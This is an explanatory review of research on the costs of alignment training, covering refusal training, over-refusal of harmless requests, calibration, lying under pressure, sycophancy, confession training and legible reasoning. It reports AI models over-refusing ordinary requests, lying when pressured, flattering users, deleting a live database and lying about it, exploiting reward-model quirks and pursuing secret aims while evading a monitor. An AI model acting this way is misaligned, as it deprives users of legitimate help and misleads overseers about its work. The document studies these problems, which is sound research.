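All of these comparisons are with a raw model. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to release a model without alignment training, but a developer could also release a model trained only to be helpful. For a later paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers started with such a model and then tried to make it harmless. Any usefulness the model loses in that second stage is the marginal tax on harmlessness.

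Bai and colleagues found that harmlessness conflicted with helpfulness, most clearly in their preference models, which score responses as InstructGPT's reward model does. A preference model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at choosing the less harmful response, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at choosing the more helpful one. Scores below chance reflect a systematic preference for the wrong response. A preference model that rewards compliance will usually pick the answer that explains how to rob a bank, and one that rewards caution will usually pick the unhelpful answer even when the question is ordinary.

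Preference models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data learned to judge both, and larger models did so better. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, became 7.4% less accurate on helpfulness, while the 52-billion-parameter model became only 1.5% less accurate. The researchers suggested that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, so they can apply the right standard to each.

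The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness returned when the researchers trained the assistants themselves. A model can get a nearly perfect score on harmful requests by replying "I can't answer that", and to learn this it only has to recognise such requests. Being helpful takes much more skill, so an early assistant became extremely cautious before it had learned to be helpful. The researchers expected it to be very hard to provoke but not very useful. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

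Bai and colleagues' data had made the problem worse. People marked the more harmful of two responses, so the assistant learned what to avoid, but the data contained few examples of a very good reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. Such a model would have to be both harmless and skilful, so training it might reduce usefulness less than training flat refusals does.

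### Refusal training in reasoning models

The optimism of 2022 did not carry over to reasoning models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause. It cites earlier research in which RLHF weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy in that research was model merging, which combines the parameters of different models. According to the survey, even the successful remedies left a slight loss. But defining the loss as inevitable doesn't show that it is, and its size varies greatly between experiments.

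*Safety Tax* isolates the loss of capability that refusal training causes in a reasoning model. The main model it tested was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had built by further training the ordinary assistant Qwen-32B-Instruct in reasoning. *Safety Tax* trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples, going through them five times, and compared two sets of examples. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with the same kind of short, fixed thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain includes a long chain of thought before the answer.

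They measured reasoning with competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. To measure harm, they asked the model 1,000 harmful questions and had another model judge the answers.

| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
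| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's reasoning score by about 31 points, to below its level before any reasoning training. Its alignment tax is therefore positive compared with either earlier model. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points, and the resulting model still reasoned much better than Qwen-32B-Instruct. But it also gave nearly twice as many harmful answers as Qwen-32B-Instruct, so it was not both safer and more capable.

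How much reasoning ability safety training took away differed between models. The researchers tested two more reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, measuring reasoning only on GPQA. A DeepSeek model lost just 1 point after SafeChain training, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The researchers suggested that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's examples. The other model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

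These results probably overstate what a careful developer would lose. The safety stage contained no mathematics, science or other ordinary work, although Ouyang and colleagues had already shown that mixing in general text prevents much of the damage. DeepSeek, in a description of its R1 model quoted in *Safety Tax*, reports improving the model's reasoning and harmlessness in the same stage of training. DirectRefusal training took only about ten minutes on eight high-end chips, so nearly all of the tax was lost performance rather than development cost.

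The measure of harm is also broad, covering bad manners as well as danger. One of the paper's example questions asks for "the f word" in Spanish. The reasoning model thought about it at length and found the right word. After SafeChain training, the model still didn't refuse, but it no longer found the right word.

### Attempts to remove the cost

Later researchers have tried to keep the refusals without damaging reasoning. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that models lose reasoning ability because the safety examples come from other models or from people, and training on them pulls a model towards an unfamiliar way of writing and thinking. They therefore had the model they were training rewrite each example in its own words. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models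 process) or commented on the task itself, they used the original text instead.

The explanation predicts that a model will lose more reasoning ability the further its training examples are from its own style, and Xie and colleagues found this correlation. They also found that as few as ten examples could teach the model to refuse effectively, which they took to mean that safety training may mostly activate knowledge the model already has. Much of the damage from training on a thousand examples might then be unnecessary.

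A second approach changes the training steps. The method of Sun and colleagues strips out any overlap with the gradients of general skills, helpful or harmful, while *SAVeR²* removes only the harmful kind. If $g_s$ is the safety gradient and $g_r$ the reasoning gradient, the corrected safety gradient is

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

A two-dimensional example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose the reasoning gradient is (1, 0). If the safety gradient is (−2, 3), the two conflict, and both methods change the safety gradient to (0, 3). If the safety gradient is (2, 3), the safety step would also improve reasoning. *SAVeR²* leaves this gradient unchanged and so can keep the negative tax, while Sun and colleagues' method still cuts it to (0, 3), removing the part that would improve reasoning.

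The rule's guarantee is only approximate, because a gradient describes what happens over a very small step. Training takes larger steps, and the errors add up. The paper proves an upper limit on the total tax. The limit depends on the size of the steps and on how sharply the gradients change along the way. It is above zero, so only experiments can show whether the tax disappears.

*SAVeR²* also replaces the single training score for a safe response with four. These reward the model for working out whether a request is harmful, for keeping dangerous content out of both its reasoning and its answer, for making the two agree, and for offering constructive advice even when it refuses. The last is close to the "hostage negotiator" behaviour that Bai and colleagues wanted. The idea is that a model which uses its reasoning to judge requests relies less on a crude habit of refusing. The researchers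 also mix in problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects, so the model practises reasoning while it learns safety.

The table below gives average scores on general skills, in percent. Each paper used its own tests, so scores are comparable only within a row. The figures for Sun and colleagues are unweighted averages of their six capability tests.

| Source | Model and training | Start | Ordinary safety training | With the remedy |
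|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal examples | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, STAR-1 examples | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, R1-ACT examples | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, example answers | 56.9 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B, pairs of better and worse answers | 49.3 | 40.4 | 49.2 |
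| *SAVeR²* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | 45.9 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| *SAVeR²* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| *SAVeR²* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 14B | 73.4 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

(For *SAVeR²*, "ordinary safety training" is reinforcement learning with a single reward for a safe response.)

Rewriting the examples preserved a lot of reasoning ability and left the model nearly as safe as ordinary training did. But the model still scored 9 to 16 points lower than it had at the start, so rewriting reduced a large alignment tax without eliminating it.

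After safety training on rewritten DirectRefusal examples, s1.1-7B did outperform Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the assistant it was made from, both on the safety tests and in its reasoning average (48.7% against 40.2%). Most of that advantage came from the reasoning training that produced s1.1-7B. Despite the higher average, its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was 20.1%, down from 57.4%. Most of that drop came before the safety training, and the 5,000-token limit on answers may have lowered the score of a model that writes out long reasoning.

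Sun and colleagues brought the alignment tax closer to zero. They trained two ordinary chat models with three methods each. The average score on general skills fell by 1.7 to 9.0 points without the projection and by 0.1 to 1.9 points with it. A few individual scores rose above the starting model's, but the average never did. The projection also added a development tax by lengthening one training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

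Readers who see only Sun and colleagues' headline figure could miss that safety improved greatly while general performance fell slightly. For Qwen2.5-7B, trained first on example answers and then on pairs, they report an "average gain" of 42.74%. This is the mean percentage change over ten tests, four of which measure safety. The score on one safety test, WildChat, rose from 16.0 to 63.6. That increase of almost 300% contributes about 30 of the 42.74 points, while the six tests of general skills together subtract almost 3. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual results alongside the aggregate.

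Only *SAVeR²* reports higher overall averages than the starting models, for its 1.5B and 14B versions. Both gains are small. The 14B model gained half a point, but its average would have fallen without the one extra AIME problem it solved, out of 30. The 7B model lost 0.7 points, including a drop from 39.8% to 33.7% on a coding test. The researchers also trained DeepSeek-R1 itself, with 671 billion parameters, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. That loss is modest, but it gives no sign that the tax turns negative as models get larger, which Bai and colleagues' results might have suggested.

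The gains don't show that safety training improved reasoning, because the models were also being trained on mathematics and coding. A fairer baseline would be the same model trained on the same reasoning problems without the safety examples. *SAVeR²* uses that baseline in its mathematical definition of the tax on a single training step, but its main results compare the finished models with the starting ones. When the researchers left out the reasoning problems, the 7B model's mathematics score fell from 93.1% to 90.6%, and its coding score from 33.7% to 30.1%. The reasoning problems therefore account for at least some of the good result.

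Together, these experiments are good evidence that the large losses in *Safety Tax* are avoidable. A developer who chooses examples carefully, protects general skills and keeps training them can make a model refuse many more harmful requests while its scores on standard tests fall by a point or two. None of the experiments shows that learning to refuse, by itself, made a model better at anything else.

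### Refusing legitimate requests

The most direct drawback of refusal training is that a model may decline requests it should have accepted, which tests of mathematics and coding don't measure. InstructGPT showed a milder form of this problem. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain answers.

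Over-refusal has the same source. If training rewards caution on harmful requests and the training data includes too few harmless requests that resemble them, the model learns to refuse requests based on surface features. It may refuse to explain how to kill a computer process, for example, because the question resembles one about killing a person. Researchers measure over-refusal by testing models on harmless requests of this kind.

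*SAVeR²* reports results on three such collections, along with safety scores, for several versions of a DeepSeek reasoning model:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| *SAVeR²* without training against over-refusal | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| *SAVeR²* with training against over-refusal | 22.3% | 96.1% |

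Each method that brought safety above 90% also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. *SAVeR²* eased this trade-off by also training the model on harmless requests that look harmful, teaching it to reason about them, conclude that they were innocent and then answer helpfully. This halved the false refusals and lowered safety by about 3 points. The resulting model was safer than STAR-1 and made fewer false refusals, but it still refused harmless requests almost five times as often as the starting model. It refused 39% of the harmless requests in FalseReject, one of the three collections, even though its training against over-refusal had used examples from the same source.

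The low tax on general skills and the lower rate of false refusals also seem to come from different models. The 7B model that averaged 64.8% on mathematics, coding and knowledge has published safety scores that match those of the version not trained against over-refusal. That version refused nearly half of the harmless requests in the table. Measuring the tax by general scores alone would miss these refusals and put it at less than one point.

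How much over-refusal affects users depends on how often they ask questions that look dangerous. Suppose such questions make up 2% of an ordinary user's requests, and safety training raises the refusal rate on them by 43 points, as in the *SAVeR²* version without the remedy. The user then loses fewer than 1 in 100 answers and may hardly notice. A toxicologist or security engineer, half of whose requests look dangerous, would lose more than 1 in 5. A company could truthfully report that its safeguards affect very few conversations while some of its professional customers find the product nearly unusable. Those customers might include people who work to prevent the harms that the refusals target.

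## Training models to be honest

People who ask a question usually want a true answer, so honesty looks like a better candidate for a negative alignment tax than refusal does. But researchers who train models to be honest have at least three aims:

- The model admits uncertainty, saying "I don't know" instead of presenting a guess as fact.
- The model doesn't lie, meaning that it doesn't assert what it disbelieves.
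- The model reports its own misconduct, such as cheating on a task.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an answer as truthful if it is true, and as honest if it is the model's best guess about what is true. A model can therefore be honest but wrong because it is ignorant, or know the truth and lie. Even a wild guess is honest if the model has no better one. Users also need to know how likely the guess is to be right, so admitting uncertainty is a separate aim.

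### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Some hallucinations start in pre-training. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out someone's birthday from other facts. The paper's mathematics implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

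Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but the usual way of scoring models discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

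As an invented example, suppose two models take a test of 100 questions:

| | Guesser | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 25 |
| Wrong | 70 | 15 |
| No answer | 0 | 60 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 30 | 25 |
| Score if each error costs one point | −40 | +10 |

The guesser gives 5 more right answers than the cautious model and 55 more wrong ones. If each error loses $x$ points, the guesser scores $30-70x$ and the cautious model scores $25-15x$, so the cautious model scores higher when $x$ is greater than 1/11. The tax on caution is 5 points if errors carry no penalty and minus 50 points if each error loses one point.

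The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the user does with it. Someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz, who will check each one anyway, loses little from a wrong answer, but a lawyer who files a document containing an invented fact may lose a great deal. One legal benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion.

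Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty as part of each question. The instructions set a confidence threshold $t$, and each wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if $p > t$. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) At the 90% threshold, the guesser in the example would score −600 and the cautious model −110. Even the cautious model answers too often by that standard, since it is right on only 25 of the 40 questions it attempts.

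The researchers want this scoring in the main benchmarks, not in a few extra tests for hallucination. If only the extra tests used it, a developer whose model learned to admit ignorance would do well on them but still lose points on the main benchmarks.

### Scores that count errors

Artificial Analysis has built a test that subtracts points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) asks factual questions and calculates

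$$100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}.$$

In early results, only 4 of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A weakness of the formula is that a model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the paper.

Since then the leading scores have risen, and twice the most accurate model has not had the best net score, as in the invented example. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of answers right. It came third on the net score, with 20, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 33. By November, Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that had become too easy. On this revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first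 on accuracy, with 68%, but third on the net score, with 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54.

The published figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 would be better for a user if the harm from a wrong answer were less than about half the benefit of a right one. Otherwise, Gemini 4 Carbon would be better.

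These models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides their willingness to abstain, so comparing them can't show how much training for honesty reduces a model's usefulness. Measuring that requires an experiment in which only the training reward changes.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ran such an experiment. They trained models to give both an answer and a number for their confidence in it. A model is well calibrated if answers that it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The reward was

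$$R = c - (q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that claims to be certain earns 0.20 on average, while a model that says 60% earns 0.36. In general, if the chance is $p$, the best confidence to state is $p$, and the average reward is then $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

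Other formulas can reward bad answers. If the reward depended only on calibration, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Adding a point for correctness doesn't always fix this. If the penalty is logarithmic instead of squared, a model that gives an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and says so, earns about −0.19 on average, while a model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

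Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with their reward and with the ordinary one, which depends only on whether the answer is right. They trained one set of models on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, and another on mathematics, then tested both sets on other subjects too. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

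| Test | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, calibrated reward | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other tests, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Five other tests, after mathematics training | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Calibration improved greatly, and accuracy changed by at most about two points. The model trained with the ordinary reward was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA and had a calibration error of 0.37, as expected from a model that reports certainty on nearly every answer. On the six other tests, that model's calibration was worse than the base model's (0.46 against 0.40), so honesty training here partly repairs damage that ordinary reasoning training does.

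The new reward increased the computation needed to run the model, because the calibrated model also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty. It used 249 tokens per HotpotQA question, about 170% more than the ordinary model's 92. Without the analysis, it used only 113 tokens, and its calibration error was still only 0.09. Honest confidence scores also make up for some of the extra computation by letting users combine several attempts more accurately. When the researchers had the model answer a question many times, weighting each answer by its confidence worked better than a simple majority vote.

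One variant had a clear alignment tax. The researchers first trained a model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1, then trained it on mathematics with the calibrated reward. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on the five other tests fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. The researchers suspect the model forgot some of what it knew. Even the more successful version had a calibration error of 0.21 or more outside its training subject, which is too high for a doctor or an engineer to rely on its confidence scores.

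Other researchers have trained models to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives a partial reward for "I don't know". A moderate reward cut wrong answers substantially without severely reducing accuracy, especially in larger models. But this approach sets the same level of caution for every user.

Training with thresholds like those that Kalai and colleagues proposed would let each user choose how confident a model must be before it answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its models were as accurate as conventionally trained ones when the threshold was zero, and gave far fewer wrong answers as the threshold rose. At a threshold of 100% they gave no wrong answers, but the same would be true of a model that never answered. Teaching a model to obey a threshold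 written in its instructions has proved harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a method for this and notes that an earlier attempt failed to make a model behave differently at different thresholds.

There is a good case that admitting uncertainty has a negative alignment tax for users who can't check every answer. That case depends on counting errors against the model, and users who only want the most right answers may still prefer a model that guesses.

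### Lying under pressure

A perfectly calibrated model could still say things it believes are false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by first using neutral questions to establish what a model believes, defined as an answer that stays consistent when nothing pushes the model to lie. A "pressure prompt" then gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. The benchmark counts the statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief, so a model that repeats a falsehood it believes is inaccurate but honest.

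The researchers wrote 1,500 such cases and tested 30 leading models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Many of the remaining answers were evasive, and no model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. An automated judge classified the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' in 86.4% of a sample.

Larger models tended to be more accurate but less honest. Among 27 models, the rank correlation with training computation was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. A developer who measured honesty by testing only for correct facts would have concluded that the larger models were more honest. Ren and colleagues note that in 2023 Anthropic used the word "honesty" for tests of whether a model gave accurate information.

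Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. The honesty score counts every case that isn't a lie as honest, including cases where the model has no consistent belief. Small models lack consistent beliefs more often, so they have fewer opportunities to lie. Still, nothing in the results suggests that models become honest just by becoming more capable.

Later results indicate that training choices matter more than size. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a study in which models of similar size and accuracy differed widely in honesty. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3% on MASK, while the other models tested scored around 45%. A capable model can evidently score well, but the comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI gave up anything to achieve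 this.

Developers can also make a model more honest without retraining it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) shifts a model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty as it writes. Three versions of the method raised Llama-3.3-70B's MASK score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest when the lie concerned known facts or facts given in the prompt, and smaller when the prompt asked for invented statistics.

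Whether such honesty adds value depends on whom the lie would deceive. In some MASK cases the model lies to its own user, who would presumably pay for the truth. In others it writes disinformation or a misleading statement for the user to show to somebody else. An honest model is less useful to that user, and it benefits readers who pay nothing. A model that lies in these cases is partly following instructions, like InstructGPT when told to be toxic. Adding a developer instruction to be honest raised Llama-2-7B's honesty score by 12.2 points, although the model still lied often.

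A high MASK score also doesn't mean that a model is bad at deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) found no statistically significant relationship between the scores of 12 models and how often they won a game as an "imposter" who has to deceive the other players. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but won about as often as the average model. Twelve models are too few to rule out a connection, and deceiving other players in a game isn't necessarily dishonest.

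### When users prefer flattery

Sometimes users benefit from a model's honesty. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

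OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It released the update because of the users' response, despite the experts' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call".

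The less honest model was the better product by the measures OpenAI was using. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so the error reached a huge audience. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with honesty and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if user tests look good. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2025) considered sycophancy an industry-wide problem with no easy fix.

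Experiments confirm that many people like agreeable answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and had more trust in the model's competence and integrity. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

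How much approval a model loses by being honest may depend on how it delivers honest answers. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an "objective" version and two sycophantic ones. The objective version scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary assistant. The ordinary assistant also had higher average scores than the sycophantic versions, so extra flattery did not raise approval. Participants found the objective version less respectful, and its lower ratings may reflect its tone as much as its content.

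Approval is a poor measure of an assistant's value when people ask for advice on health, money or relationships, because they may be pleased with bad advice for months before they discover the harm. Honesty could therefore have a negative alignment tax over a year but appear to have a positive one in a test that lasts an afternoon. A developer who trains on immediate ratings will respond to the short-term result.

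### Training models to confess

A model's honest account of what it has done can be more valuable than an honest answer to a question. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites a news report that a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database and then lied about it when the user asked. An immediate admission would have helped that customer. Self-reports could also help developers by revealing misconduct that no test had anticipated.

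OpenAI's "confessions" training, which Joglekar and colleagues described in December 2025, has the model write a confession after its main answer. Training rewards the confession for honesty, regardless of how well the main answer did. Suppose a model earns 10 points by exploiting a flaw in a coding test. If it lost those points by admitting this, training would teach it to stay silent. With a separate reward, it keeps the 10 points and earns a further reward for the admission, so it gains nothing by hiding the exploit. However, the confession reward doesn't discourage the cheating itself, which still earns 10 points.

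*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method missed little of the misbehaviour it was meant to detect. The paper also notes that the method could in theory make the model worse at its main task, because both kinds of training change the same parameters. The separate rewards remove a conflict between incentives but don't prevent this interference.

Dietz and colleagues avoid the interference by training an "honest persona" in a small set of additional parameters. These stay off while the model answers the user. The developer then switches them on, and the persona reviews the answer with access to the model's internal state. The user never sees the review, and the persona doesn't change the main model's answers.

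The researchers tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a reward model and to deny doing so. The persona caught 96.6% of the answers that exploited a quirk and cleared 95.3% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 96%. An ordinary Llama model that reviewed the same answers from outside caught only 46.1%. The paper contrasts its 96% with "near 0%" for earlier methods, but the two figures aren't comparable, because a model that never confesses would miss every bad answer and clear every good one, for an overall accuracy of 50%.

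Dietz and colleagues claim a "zero alignment tax", which is true of the main model's performance, but the reviews take computation. The most accurate version has to process the whole conversation again before each review, and a version that needs less computation was only 85–87% accurate. False alarms also take up staff time. If 100 out of 100,000 answers involved misconduct, then at the rates in the experiment the persona would catch about 97 of them and wrongly flag about 4,700 others, so only 1 flag in 50 would be correct.

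### From facts to a model's own aims

Even if training makes models honest about ordinary facts such as birthdays, a sceptic could doubt that it makes them honest about themselves. A model with an aim that its developers would dislike has a reason to hide that aim, but no such reason to hide an ordinary fact.

Li and colleagues tested whether training a model to be honest about its factual answers also makes it honest about secret aims. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a false answer. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly. None of the training conversations concerned secret aims.

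The researchers then gave the model long tasks whose instructions included a secret aim and an order to conceal it. In one task it booked travel for visitors but had to use only American Airlines, even though other flights were much cheaper. In another it had to share a user's location with an outsider. Before the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret aim. Afterwards it nearly always admitted having one, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the aim's details, depending on the task.

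A further experiment suggests that honesty carried over, rather than accuracy. The researchers chose hard questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. When they trained it to give the true answers, which it did not believe, it mostly stopped confessing to secret aims. Training it to give the false answers it believed restored much of the effect.

The training didn't make the model behave better. It pursued its secret aims as successfully as before and evaded a monitoring system just as often. Its scores on three difficult tests of science, mathematics and expert knowledge didn't fall significantly once the researchers told it to reason step by step. But when instructions from a developer and a user conflicted, it followed the developer's only 61% of the time, down from 72%. Companies that build products on a model rely on such obedience, so for them the drop is a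 positive alignment tax. The drop also makes the confessions harder to interpret, because the model had to disobey an instruction to confess. Li and colleagues think that weaker obedience contributed to the confessions but probably wasn't the main cause.

The model in this experiment could read its secret aims in its instructions. An aim learned in training might be harder to confess. The honest persona offers some evidence here, because the Llama model had learned its quirks in training. One version of the persona reached 96% accuracy even though its own training included no examples of reward hacking or closely related behaviour. But researchers had planted those quirks deliberately and could describe each in a sentence. A model might learn to pursue an aim that it can't put into words, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not reveal it.

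Models also confess to aims they don't have. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested an ordinary version of Llama-3.3-70B with 22 yes-or-no questions about secret aims and training. The model gave false confessions on four of them, including a claim that it had been trained to conceal an objective. An investigator who believed that answer would look for an objective that nobody had trained into the model, and one who had learned to discount such answers might ignore a true confession.

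## Making reasoning legible

Overseers can read a model's confession after the work is done, but they can also read the reasoning it writes along the way, if they can follow it. Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow and check a piece of reasoning. Making reasoning more legible could have a negative alignment tax, since customers also want to know whether an answer is right. In 2023, OpenAI researchers claimed to have found a negative alignment tax in a method that rewards correct reasoning steps.

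### Rewarding correct steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model to judge solutions to mathematics problems. Outcome supervision trains the reward model only on whether the final answer was right, while process supervision also shows it where the first mistake occurred. For process supervision, people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions.

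The process-supervised model estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the whole solution. If five steps each get 98%, the solution scores about 90%. If one of them gets 20% instead, the score drops to about 18%.

To test the reward models, the researchers used best-of-n sampling. A model built from GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. The process-supervised model picked correct solutions for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of difficult math problems. The outcome-supervised model did worse, and the gap widened as the number of solutions grew. On more than 200 questions from recent math and science exams, process supervision scored 72.9%, outcome supervision scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

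These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions. The large process-supervised model, rather than humans, labelled the solutions, and process supervision again did better. They think this is because most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a reward model learns little from a label that only marks an attempt as wrong. An earlier study of grade-school mathematics had found no difference in final performance between the two methods, which they attribute to its smaller number of step labels.

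Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax", by which they meant a performance tax. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the performance gain at about 8% and notes that the labels took a lot of labour, which Leike would count as a development tax.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the quotation suggests. The reward model only ranked finished solutions, and the researchers did not use it to train the model that wrote them, so the results don't show that step rewards make a model reason better or more legibly. Lightman and colleagues did not measure the safety benefit either. They argued that rewarding steps people endorse should produce reasoning people can follow and give a model less incentive to exploit flaws in the scoring of final answers. They also said nobody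 knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics, where labellers can usually tell whether a step is correct.

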